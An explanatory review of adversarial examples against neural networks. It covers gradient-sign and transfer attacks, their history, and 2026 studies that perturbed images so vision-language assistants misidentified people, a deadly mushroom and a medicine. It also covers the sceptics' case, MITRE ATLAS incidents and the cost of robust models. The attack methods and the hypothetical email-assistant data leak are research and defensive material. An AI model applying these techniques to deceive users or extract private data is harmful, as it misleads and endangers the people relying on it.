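# What small input changes to neural networks can do to information integrity, privacy, security and safety

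## How small input changes mislead neural networks

A neural network is a computer program that gets its behaviour from numbers fitted to examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Neural networks recognise faces, filter email, read medical scans and help to steer vehicles. In many of them, a change to the input that a person would not notice, or would think nothing of, can turn a correct output into a wrong one. Such a change, called a perturbation, may be a slight shift in pixel values, a sticker on a road sign or a few altered bytes in a file. If someone chose the perturbation to make the network err, the altered input is called an adversarial example. An unintended perturbation, caused by fog, glare, blur, dirt or a noisy sensor, is called an ordinary disturbance. A network is non-robust if its output goes wrong under changes that should not matter.

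Albarghouthi (2021) writes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that changing a few pixels in a photo of him should not change a network's output from "person" to "cupboard", and that a minor tweak to a malicious program should not make a detector classify it as safe to install.

### From pixels to a class

A classifier is a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat", "dog" and "truck". Each input is a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Image files usually record each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software divides it by 255 to rescale it to between 0 and 1.

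Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define a neuron, the basic unit of a network, as a calculation that multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice of function keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. A network arranges many neurons in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The last layer produces one score per class. The softmax function then rescales these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the class with the largest number is the output.

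At some layer before the last, the network turns the image into a shorter list of numbers, called its embedding. Face-recognition systems compare embeddings to decide whether two photographs show the same person. Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, also generate their answers from embeddings. An attacker can therefore target the embedding even when the system has no class label to change.

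Training adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce the average value of a loss function over the training examples. The loss for an example is large when the network assigns the correct class a low probability. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that nothing in this standard procedure requires the network to resist adversarial examples.

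### A formal definition

Let f(x) be the class that a network assigns to an input x, and suppose that f(x) is correct. An adversarial example is an input x + δ that the network misclassifies, although every entry of δ is at most ε in size and a person sees no relevant change. The number ε is called the perturbation budget. A common choice for images is 8/255, which lets each colour value rise or fall by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats the standard example, in which a network correctly classifies a photograph of a panda but misclassifies an altered copy that looks the same to a person.

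How a person perceives the change matters most, but it is also the hardest part to express mathematically, and the budget ε only approximates it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) starts from a set of allowed perturbations that should capture what people perceive as similar, uses the ε limit in its experiments, and leaves better measures of similarity to future work. The limit can allow changes that people easily see and exclude changes that they would consider unimportant. On MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25, a quarter of the whole range from black to white. Anyone can see a change of that size, but people still read the digit without trouble. Shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels can change many individual values by far more than 8/255, though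 people would still consider it the same photograph.

Outside images, "small" has to be defined differently. Biggio and Roli (2017) stress in *Wild Patterns* that someone who alters a malicious program has to keep it working, and a spammer has to keep the message readable. In these settings, the limit on changes might be a number of words or bytes.

### Why chosen changes do so much more than random ones

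A classifier with a single neuron is enough to explain the effect. The neuron computes one score, the weighted sum of all 150,528 values of an image. A positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". In this simplified example, all the weights have the same size m, but some are positive and some negative.

An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can lower the score by decreasing every value that has a positive weight and increasing every value that has a negative one, each by the full 8/255, or about 0.031. Each change lowers the score by about 0.031m. None of the changes is noticeable, but together all 150,528 lower the score by about 4,722m.

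Random noise of the same size also changes each value by 8/255, but up or down with equal probability. Each contribution is as large as before, but most of them cancel. The typical size of their sum (its standard deviation) grows only with the square root of the number of values, and is about 12m. The chosen perturbation has an effect √150,528, or about 388, times as large.

Suppose also that the unaltered picture has a score of 500m, which clearly makes it a "cat". Random noise would need a draw 41 standard deviations from the mean to change that label, which in practice never happens. The attacker shifts the score by nine times the amount needed, so changing each value by less than one brightness step would be enough. For random noise to produce a typical shift of 500m, each value would have to move by more than the full range from black to white.

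The factor of 388 is the upper limit for an image of this size, because it assumes equal weights. If the weights follow a bell curve, the factor falls to about 310. The limit rises with the number of input values, because more tiny changes can add up. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, it is 28.

Real networks have many layers and are not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced this explanation, argued that such networks are still close enough to linear for it to apply, because designers favour nearly linear components that are easy to train. They tested the idea with an attack that treats the network as linear around the given image. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the attack raised one multi-layer network's error rate to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. This is good evidence that near-linear behaviour is enough to cause the weakness, though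 it does not rule out other causes.

Researchers have also proposed other causes. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes the linear account as generally accepted but proposes a different one. One explanation in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) is that networks learn patterns in the data that predict the class but that people cannot interpret, and that perturbations alter those patterns. Researchers have not settled on a cause, but experiments show directly that chosen changes affect networks differently from random ones.

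### Passing a noise test and failing under attack

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared random noise with perturbations chosen to mislead a classifier of MNIST digits. The classifier still got 51% right when the random noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits. Chosen perturbations about a sixteenth as strong reduced its accuracy to zero.

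Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared adversarial and random perturbations in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 pairs of classes. For each image they could attack successfully, they measured the smallest perturbation in the attack direction that changed the network's classification. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations of that size on the same image, and repeated the test at two, five and ten times the size. Even at ten times the size, random noise did not change the classification of most of the images. In their example from the network trained on aeroplanes and cats, the adversarial change is hard to see, whereas the random noise makes the aeroplane itself hard to make out.

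Sutton and colleagues also proved that this combination of accuracy, resistance to random noise and vulnerability to small, deliberate changes should be expected when inputs consist of many numbers. Their model has two classes of data, each filling a ball of radius 1 in n-dimensional space, and a flat boundary halfway between the two centres. Suppose each centre is 0.05 from the boundary. When n is large, nearly all the points in a ball are about as far from the boundary as its centre is, so the classifier is almost always right, but a push of little more than 0.05 straight towards the boundary makes it wrong. A random push is much less effective because nearly all of its length runs parallel to the boundary. With n = 196,608, the number of values in a 256 by 256 colour image, a random push of length 2.5 typically moves a point only about 0.006 towards the boundary or away from it. If the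 points are spread evenly through the balls, the theorem limits the chance that such a push causes an error to about two in a billion. Sutton and colleagues caution that the result applies to noise of a fixed total length, whereas the total length of noise with a fixed strength per pixel increases with image size.

A noise test measures less than its name may suggest. For example, *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes adding random noise to the test inputs many times and reporting an error level that the network stays below with 95% probability. This is useful to someone worried about random noise from a cheap sensor, but it does not limit the error an attacker can cause, because attackers do not choose their changes at random.

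Training on noisy images does not prevent these errors either. When Goodfellow and colleagues added random noise up to the strength of the attack during training, the error rate under attack was still 86% in one version and 90% in another, compared with 89% without the noise. Adversarial training, in which the developer trains the network on adversarial examples, helps more, but it has drawbacks that later evidence will show.

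Many ordinary disturbances, such as fog, glare and blur, change neighbouring values together, so the cancelling that protects a network from independent random noise only partly works. Although these disturbances are not optimised to mislead the network, tests with independent noise are a poor guide to how it will perform in bad weather, as well as under deliberate attack.

### How attackers find a perturbation

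With a deep network nobody can read the right signs off a single row of weights. The attacker uses the gradient instead, which is a list with one number for each input value that indicates how fast the loss rises as that value increases. Training software already computes gradients in order to adjust the weights, and the same calculation works for the input. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

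δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss for the input x with its correct class y, and the sign is +1 or −1 for each value. In the linear example, this is exactly the attacker's best choice. In a deep network it is an approximation, because the gradient changes as the input changes. Stronger methods therefore take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and pull the result back whenever it exceeds the budget. Mądry and colleagues started this procedure from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar values of the loss, so the attacker does not need a lucky starting point.

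All this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the network's internal values. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know them and usually relies on a transfer attack, which means computing the perturbation on a network they have and using it against the one they can't inspect. This works because different networks often make mistakes on the same altered inputs, though how often varies widely. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for each of six MNIST classifiers and tested them on the other five, with error rates from 2% to 87%. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two networks and the data.

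An attacker who trains a stand-in network on separate data relies somewhat on luck, according to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018). The odds improve if the attacker can send inputs to the target and train the stand-in to copy its answers, an approach that *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extends to several kinds of machine learning. Some attacks use no stand-in and search by trial and error on the target itself, which usually takes far more time per example. The official taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability under separate headings. Biggio and Roli observe that even a black-box attacker of an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and has a fair idea of what the training pictures looked like.

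Reports of attacks also differ in what they count as a success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce the specific output the attacker chose. Szegedy and colleagues carried out a targeted attack by altering varied photographs so that a well-known image classifier labelled all of them "ostrich". With a thousand possible classes, an untargeted attacker has 999 ways to succeed and a targeted attacker has one, so a high untargeted success rate is weak evidence of how much control the attacker has. For someone who only wants to get past a filter with two outputs, "block" and "allow", the two measures are the same because the only wrong output is the one the attacker wants.

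### How researchers discovered the problem

Biggio and Roli object to the many papers that date the subject from the work on deep networks. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-placed changes of wording could get spam past linear filters and leave the message readable. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that Biggio, Corona and colleagues put online in 2017, used gradients to attack non-linear classifiers too, including small neural networks, and found that detectors of malicious PDF files were easy to evade. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) credits them with the first demonstration of this kind, ahead of the discovery in deep networks. That came at the end of 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues reported that imperceptible changes could alter the output of the best image classifiers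 of the day, and coined the term "adversarial examples". A year later Goodfellow and colleagues supplied the linear explanation and the fast method, which let anyone with a copy of a network produce such examples in bulk. The discovery in deep networks surprised people working on computer vision, where nobody had been trying to cheat the classifier, whereas security researchers had expected an opponent from the start.

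### What can be lost, and when

A successful attack can damage information integrity, privacy or security. Information integrity means that nobody has falsified what people or systems take to be true. An attacker could damage it by submitting a slightly altered photograph of a peaceful march to a news agency that captions photographs automatically. If the software captions the photograph "riot", the agency sends its subscribers a false caption.

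Privacy is a person's control over who learns what about them. For example, a woman might use an assistant program that reads her email and can send replies. A stranger could email her a holiday picture containing a perturbation that causes the assistant to send him her address and her appointments for the week.

Security is a computer system's ability to keep out unauthorized people and programs. For example, a company's mail filter might classify a malicious attachment as harmless because the attacker changed a few hundred bytes, and the attachment would then land in an employee's inbox. Specialists would also file this case under "integrity", because in Biggio and Roli's scheme an integrity violation is an attack that evades detection while the system otherwise runs normally. Information integrity, as defined above, is by contrast about whether people come to believe something false or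 systems treat it as true.

In each of these cases, the network's error causes harm only if someone or something acts on it. The caption does no damage until the agency publishes it, and the attachment does none until it runs. If a classifier misses a fracture on a perturbed X-ray, a doctor who looks at the same X-ray may well see it, because the perturbation would not mislead a human eye. But if software closes the case based on the classifier's output, the patient goes home with an untreated fracture.

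The doctor here is an independent check, a second source of evidence that does not fail for the same reason as the first. A second network may not qualify, because a perturbation made for one network often misleads others. A check is also more useful if it comes while the error can still be corrected and is only a nuisance or an expense. Whether an error can grow into a catastrophic failure, one that causes death, large-scale damage or irreversible harm, depends largely on the system around the network. When that system is an agent, a model that carries out actions such as clicking, buying or sending files, there can be no time for a check. The woman's assistant, for example, has sent her address before she has opened the message.

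## The view that perturbations are already a practical danger

For about ten years, the best-known adversarial examples harmed nobody. They made classifiers label a panda a gibbon, or a cat guacamole. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) concede in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that such attacks "mostly remained a theoretical curiosity" and that critics could reasonably ask "so what?" The critics they cite include Florian Tramèr, a co-author of the paper, and Olsson (2019), who warned in *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* that journalists and policymakers often mistake an open research problem for a realistic account of who would attack a system and how. Carlini (2021) told colleagues that they had become very good at generating adversarial examples and should now attack real systems, such as content filters and malware detectors, under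 realistic assumptions. In a later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he still said of the cat labelled guacamole that "this is not a real threat", though he thought the error pointed to something fundamental about machine learning.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the way people use networks has changed. Anyone who looks at a cat labelled "guacamole" can see the mistake, but people often ask vision-language models questions they can't answer themselves. Users of the social network X ask Grok, its built-in assistant, whether a news photograph is real, and shoppers ask ChatGPT which of two watches to buy. If a perturbation makes the assistant misread the picture, it presents the attacker's falsehood to the user as its own considered judgement. Zhang and colleagues call this "AI authority laundering".

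### The argument

The argument starts from the claim that attackers can mislead networks in everyday use. A vision-language model uses an image encoder to turn a picture into an embedding. If a perturbation moves this embedding close to that of a different picture, the rest of the model processes the input as if it were that other picture. Zhang and colleagues produced such errors in GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2, among others.

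The next claim is that such products are vulnerable to transfer attacks, the only kind Zhang and colleagues used. They computed their perturbations on several versions of CLIP, a public network that gives a picture and a matching caption similar embeddings. Starting from one picture, they changed the pixels in small gradient steps until all the CLIP versions gave it an embedding close to the target's, usually within a budget of 8/255. This kind of attack dates from 2016, and they chose an old method so that their results would show the least an attacker can do.

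Perturbations transfer between systems partly because products share parts. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) explains that an attacker can develop a perturbation on an open model and use it against any system with the same image encoder. Zhang and colleagues suggest a broader reason, which is that perturbations seem to contain features of the target that many networks recognise, rather than exploit a quirk of one network. When they started with a random image and moved its embedding towards that of the text "Elon Musk is smoking", a figure resembling Musk became visible, along with fragments of the words.

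The argument also depends on people and programs relying on a model's output without checking it against the input. A fact-checking assistant is only useful to someone who can't easily check the fact, and a shopping agent saves time because the buyer doesn't compare every product photograph.

Finally, an attacker needs a reason to make the change invisible. Zhang and colleagues accept that in many older scenarios a plain sticker or a strange input would have worked just as well, because nobody was looking closely. Invisibility matters when a person sees the same picture as the model, cannot judge its content unaided and trusts the model's reading, because visible tampering would make that person doubt the answer. In one of their examples, a user posts a photograph of a death cap, a deadly mushroom that many people would not recognize, and recommends eating it. A perturbation brings the photograph's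 embedding close to that of the edible oyster mushroom. When another user asks Grok whether the recommendation is sound, Grok confirms it.

### Model, adversary and observer

Zhang and colleagues describe every such attack in terms of three parties. The model takes in a picture and a prompt (the accompanying question or instruction) and produces a response. The adversary controls the picture and sometimes the prompt. The observer is the person or system that receives the content the attack passes off as legitimate.

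An attack succeeds only if the model's response serves the adversary's purpose and the observer cannot tell the exchange apart from the one the adversary wants it to resemble. An altered picture fails the first condition if it leaves the model's answer unchanged, and the second if users can see that someone has doctored it.

The adversary's purpose determines who the observer is and what they should see. If the adversary is spreading a false story or slandering someone, the observer is a reader, who should see an ordinary picture. If a seller is manipulating a shopping agent, the observer may be an auditor who inspects the listing weeks later, and the photograph should look like a routine upload. If someone is smuggling forbidden material past a content filter, human viewers should recognise the material but the model should not.

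An attacker can misuse two kinds of trust in a model. Readers believe the model's statements, and Zhang and colleagues call this trust epistemic authority. The filter case involves what they call compliance authority, where a platform may take the model's willingness to process a picture as a sign that the picture is acceptable.

### What an attacker with full control could do

To find the limits of such attacks, Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker called the perception oracle. It can show the observer one picture and make the model perceive a completely different one, with no technical obstacles, and can sometimes choose the prompt too. The model then answers honestly about the picture it perceives. A real attacker only approximates the oracle's control, so no real perturbation of this kind can achieve anything the oracle can't.

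In their example, a user asks an assistant with access to current news, "Who died today?", and an attacker wants it to answer falsely that Elon Musk did. Even complete control over what the model perceives in a picture would not produce this answer, because a photograph of Musk is not evidence that he died, and the assistant will find no news report of his death.

The attack is more effective if the attacker also writes the question. He posts an image of a headline saying that a famous billionaire has died, altered so that the model processes it as a photograph of Musk, and asks, "Who is it?" The model outputs "Elon Musk", which is the correct answer for such a photograph. Readers see the headline and the answer together and conclude that Musk is dead, although the model's output doesn't mention a death.

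In the failed version, the news search is an independent check because the perturbed picture can't change what newspapers have published. A search that starts from the picture itself lacks this protection. When Zhang and colleagues gave Google's reverse image search a photograph of Donald Trump perturbed to be identified as Musk, it returned results about Musk.

### Why an honest model can still mislead

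Some attacks undo an assistant's training to be honest and harmless and to refuse certain requests. A jailbreak gets a model to break its own rules, and a prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model processes, so that it follows the attacker instead of the user. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that use neither method. They perturbed a photograph of a box of Tylenol, a common painkiller that doctors generally consider safe in pregnancy, so that the image's embedding resembled that of Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. When asked whether the product was safe in pregnancy, Grok 4.2 warned that it was not, which would have been correct and valuable advice for Roaccutane.

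More honesty training would not have changed this answer, because the model was not lying. Such training could make the attack more effective, since people have more reason to believe a model with a good record. Zhang and colleagues therefore call defences such as safety training and refusal training irrelevant to these attacks.

That goes a little too far, because Zhang and colleagues' own results show that how a model responds can limit the damage. When they asked the pregnancy question without restricting the length of the reply, Grok named Roaccutane, which would alert anyone holding a box of Tylenol. When the prompt asked for a single sentence, Grok left the name out. A model that always stated what it recognised before giving advice would still misread the picture, but its users would have a chance to notice. Zhang and colleagues recommend something similar. Refusals are a less dependable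 safeguard. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 declined to identify the man in a perturbed news article about a drug arrest, so that attack failed, but both wrongly named Musk when the article was an actor's obituary.

### How well the premises hold

The best-supported claim is that attackers can mislead the kind of network now in use. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, with full access to its internal values. An attack counted as successful only if the model named the attacker's object, confirmed that it was in the picture and denied that the original object was there. This happened in 38% of cases when each colour value could change by up to 4 steps out of 255, and in 72% when the limit was 16 steps. On video, a limit of one step was enough in 36% of cases. The perturbations did not have to work on other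 models or survive image compression, so these figures measure the model's vulnerability rather than what an outsider could do to it.

Outsiders need larger changes, which are easier to see. Attacks that rely on transfer typically use budgets of 8/255 to 16/255. At 4/255, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues almost never got a model to name a public figure of their choosing. The medicine box needed 32/255, an eighth of the whole brightness range, because models read printed text well. The researchers admit that their perturbations are not fully invisible, but argue that an attacker doesn't have to fool everyone. This is persuasive for a rumour or an overpriced watch, where the attacker gains from each careless viewer, but less so when the attacker has one particular victim and one attempt.

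It is harder to establish how far people rely on these answers. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a count of about 1.56 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity, another AI assistant, between February and September 2025. *Asking Grok* (2026) points out that other users can read Grok's replies, which appear publicly in the conversation. But in Wack and Warren's own sample from early 2026, only 5% of the answered requests asked whether an image or video was authentic, while about 90% asked whether a claim was true. Some of those claims will have come with pictures, so an attacker could have opportunities in more than 5% of requests. On the other hand, the AI model that sorted the requests classed almost a quarter as rhetorical or as containing no question, and Wack and Warren cite research showing that Grok's answers often reach only small audiences.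 The laundering experiments measured what models answered, but not how many people would have believed those answers.

The weakest premise is that perturbations carry over to models the attacker cannot inspect, at least for targeted attacks, which most of these are. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, explain that such a perturbation has to make models with different designs recognize the same content. In the laundering paper's test with photographs of public figures, four models failed to name the right person in 84% to 96% of cases but named the person the attacker chose in only 22% to 54%.

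Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, found a far wider gap when the attacker wanted the model to output a particular phrase, such as a web address. They asked four open models ordinary questions about clean and perturbed photographs and compared 6,615 pairs of answers. The answer changed in 66.4% of the pairs, but content related to the attacker's phrase appeared in only 0.76%, and the phrase itself in two pairs. One model, BLIP-2, accounted for a third of the pairs and its answers never changed, so the other models' answers changed almost every time. Part of the gap arises because the method loses some detail of the phrase when converting it into a perturbation. The result is therefore a poor estimate of the success rate of attacks that swap one object for another, but it is a good reason to check whether a reported "success" means that the answer changed or that the attacker's content appeared.

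The same caution applies to tests on commercial models. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports targeted success of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that, under a strict similarity threshold of 0.9, its best attack succeeded in only 3.3% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The two papers used different attacks, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. Newer models are also not consistently more robust. The first paper's attack succeeded more often on Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6, while *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found small GPT-5 models more robust than their GPT-4.1 counterparts.

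A low success rate offers less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can test pictures on a private account and publish only one that works. If each new picture had an independent 22% chance of working, ten attempts would give a 92% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, because some combinations of picture and target keep failing.

All of these attacks require the attacker to control the picture. A seller controls his own product photographs, and anyone who posts on a social network controls what they post. Sabotaging a rival's product is harder, because the seller would have to get an altered photograph into the rival's listing or somewhere else the shopping agent will find it. If a forager photographs a mushroom with her own phone and an assistant gives her a wrong answer about it, the error won't come from a perturbation that a stranger put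 into someone else's photograph.

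## The view that attackers have easier routes and robust models cost too much

Sceptics accept that perturbations can mislead neural networks, but doubt that many attackers would compute one when cruder methods work with less effort. They add that robust models, which resist perturbations, make more mistakes on ordinary inputs and cost more to train, so adopting one may harm a company more than the attacks would.

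### Whether an attacker needs an invisible change

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues asked what real attackers are free to do. They counted well over fifty papers on defences that followed much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly drawn input and may change it only within a budget ε. They looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example.

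In the cases they did find, attackers had more freedom. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video, but his viewers don't mind if he crops the picture or films a television screen. A spammer can design an image from scratch as long as it carries the advertisement. A malware author can rewrite a program in any way as long as it still works, and a thief who holds a false face up to a stolen phone needs to fool only the phone.

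Researchers often justified their work with the example of a stop sign altered so slightly that only a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that an attacker could knock the sign over or put a bag over it. Either method works in any light and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Designers of self-driving cars already have to prepare for missing signs, because the wind blows some down.

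The crude attack cannot always fully replace a subtle one. Other drivers can see and report a fallen sign, whereas a subtle alteration might stay in place for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues accepted that subtlety can help an attacker deny responsibility or continue for longer, but they considered it an advantage rather than a requirement.

The attacks on AI assistants that Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues described in 2026 are closer to what Gilmer and colleagues had looked for, since visible tampering would make readers suspicious. But the attacker still chooses the picture. Someone who wants to pass off a death cap as edible can alter any photograph of one, and the result only has to look like an ordinary photograph, because readers never see the original. Gilmer and colleagues were therefore right that the budget ε describes such attackers poorly, but this is no reason to expect less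 harm, because an attacker who isn't bound by the budget has more options.

### What attackers do instead

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial examples. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, for cases that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations, and reported at a conference in 2023 that they had found none.

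Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing samples, so human experts had to sort them. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Among the rest, the researchers examined a small set of evasive pages and found tricks that had been known for decades.

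This is good evidence that crude tricks still work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses computed ones, because the sample contained only pages that left the detector uncertain. A strong adversarial example can make a network confidently wrong, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with handwritten digits. The sample would have missed any phishing page that the detector confidently passed as harmless. It would be more likely to include pages from an attacker who stopped as soon as the classification changed, when the detector was still uncertain.

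In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few test submissions as possible. The winning team needed 320 submissions and the third-place team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing, without using gradients. The third-place team handed in its solution first, and the winners handed in theirs last. The number of submissions, which research papers usually count, is therefore a poor measure of how much work an attack takes. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

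Attackers also face more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues described Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block mass attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many inputs, and few events reach the deep networks at the end. The system also delays its response, so a spammer can't easily tell which change affected the result.

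Some of the more recent support for the claim repeats earlier work. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade intrusion detection, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues, who were more cautious. At the end of their presentation, they asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

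### The cases in MITRE's collection

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems that includes case studies. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, used it to look for malicious attacks outside the laboratory. They dropped cases that had no other detailed source and cases in which people misled a system by hand, such as the Twitter users who taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages. They then added well-known papers that presented their attacks as practical, which brought the total to eight cases.

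| Case | What happened | Remedy according to Raff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance malware detector | Outsiders extracted the product's list of trusted features, added some to malicious files and told the company | A robust model, one of the few workable options |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Outsiders built a copy of the filter's model, used it for a transfer attack and disclosed the weakness | None in particular, since other parts of the system still worked |
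| Hat against face recognition | Academics printed a computed pattern and wore it on a hat | Cropping or a human check |
| Voice authentication | Academics played a computed sound while speaking | Accepting only registered devices |
| Translation service | Academics trained a copy on its answers | None |
| Face-recognition data leak | A misconfigured server exposed training data and code | Safer storage, with a robust model as a second defence |
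| Chinese tax office | Criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes | Registration in person and cryptographic keys |
| Search results | Google accused Microsoft of copying them, which Microsoft denied | None |

Computed perturbations played a part in the spam, hat and voice cases, but none of those attackers set out to do harm. The tax fraud was plainly criminal, but the criminals impersonated people with deepfakes instead of slightly altering an input. This finding is more striking because Raff and colleagues had removed manual attacks and added academic ones, which should have raised the share of computed perturbations. But eight cases are too few to estimate how often anything happens, and requiring a second detailed source may have excluded attacks that victims kept quiet about.

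The catalogue also includes tests. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, or CTID (2024), said that its new case studies came from real attacks or from realistic exercises by red teams, which attack a system to test it. In one exercise, described on the website PromptRiskDB, a red team with access to the target model and its data computed misleading inputs offline, then used them to fool the live service. According to PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, MITRE's own team misled a commercial face-identification service. These exercises are evidence that computed attacks can work on commercial products, but not that criminals use them.

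ATLAS has grown quickly since the review. It contained 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new case studies from the latest phase of work and wider coverage of language models and agents. For example, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes an analysis of incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight.

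The newer cases include malware that the security group Check Point Research found in circulation in June 2025 and that PromptRiskDB lists as a real incident. Its author had embedded a prompt injection in the program, a much cruder method than computing a perturbation. The security company Trend Micro contributed a case of data poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with a model's training data instead of its inputs. Both cases fit Raff and colleagues' finding, but they are only two of many additions and do not establish that it still holds for the whole collection.

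MITRE now also grades each technique by the evidence for its use. "Feasible" means the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "realized" means a real attacker has used it. Even a grade of "realized" for evasion would not settle the dispute, because an attacker can evade a model with either a line of text or a computed perturbation.

### Protection without a robust model

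Raff and colleagues concluded that robust models help most when attackers have gained inside knowledge of the model through a data theft, or when customers receive a copy of the model, as they do with antivirus software, and an attacker can reverse-engineer it. In other situations, they generally preferred measures outside the model. A company can require a credit card or security key for access, add rules written by people, or retrain the model every few months so that old perturbations stop working.

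These measures work less well against transfer attacks, which depend less on testing the target. Retraining may not help much either if the new version still responds to the same perturbations. Raff and colleagues cite research in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. However, the transfer attacks of Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues on current vision-language models succeeded much more often than 33% of the time when any wrong answer counted as a success.

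Raff and colleagues are also less dismissive than their title suggests. They rate evasion as "realistic" for attackers who have little or partial knowledge of a model, and say they based their likelihood estimates on their own judgement.

### When a robust model is worth its cost

Their case against robust models rests on a comparison of expected costs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy that a robust model gives up, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary error costs c_n and an error under attack costs c_a. The average cost per input is then:

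Ordinary model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p

Robust model: c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p(1 − A + z)

The ordinary model fails on every attacked input. The robust model does not resist every attack in this equation, although Raff and colleagues' text describes it that way. It errs on attacked inputs as often as on any others, at the rate 1 − A + z. Subtracting one line from the other shows that the robust model is cheaper when p(A − z)c_a is greater than (1 − p)z c_n, or

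c_a / c_n > (1 − p)z / (p(A − z))

Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and the robust one 85%, so that A = 0.95 and z = 0.10. If 1% of a million inputs are attacks, the robust model prevents 8,500 errors on those 10,000 inputs but makes 99,000 more errors on the other 990,000. An error on an attacked input must therefore do about 12 times as much harm as an ordinary error before the robust model is the better choice. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, the robust model prevents 85 errors on attacked inputs and adds 99,990 ordinary ones, so an error on an attacked input must do about 1,180 times as much harm.

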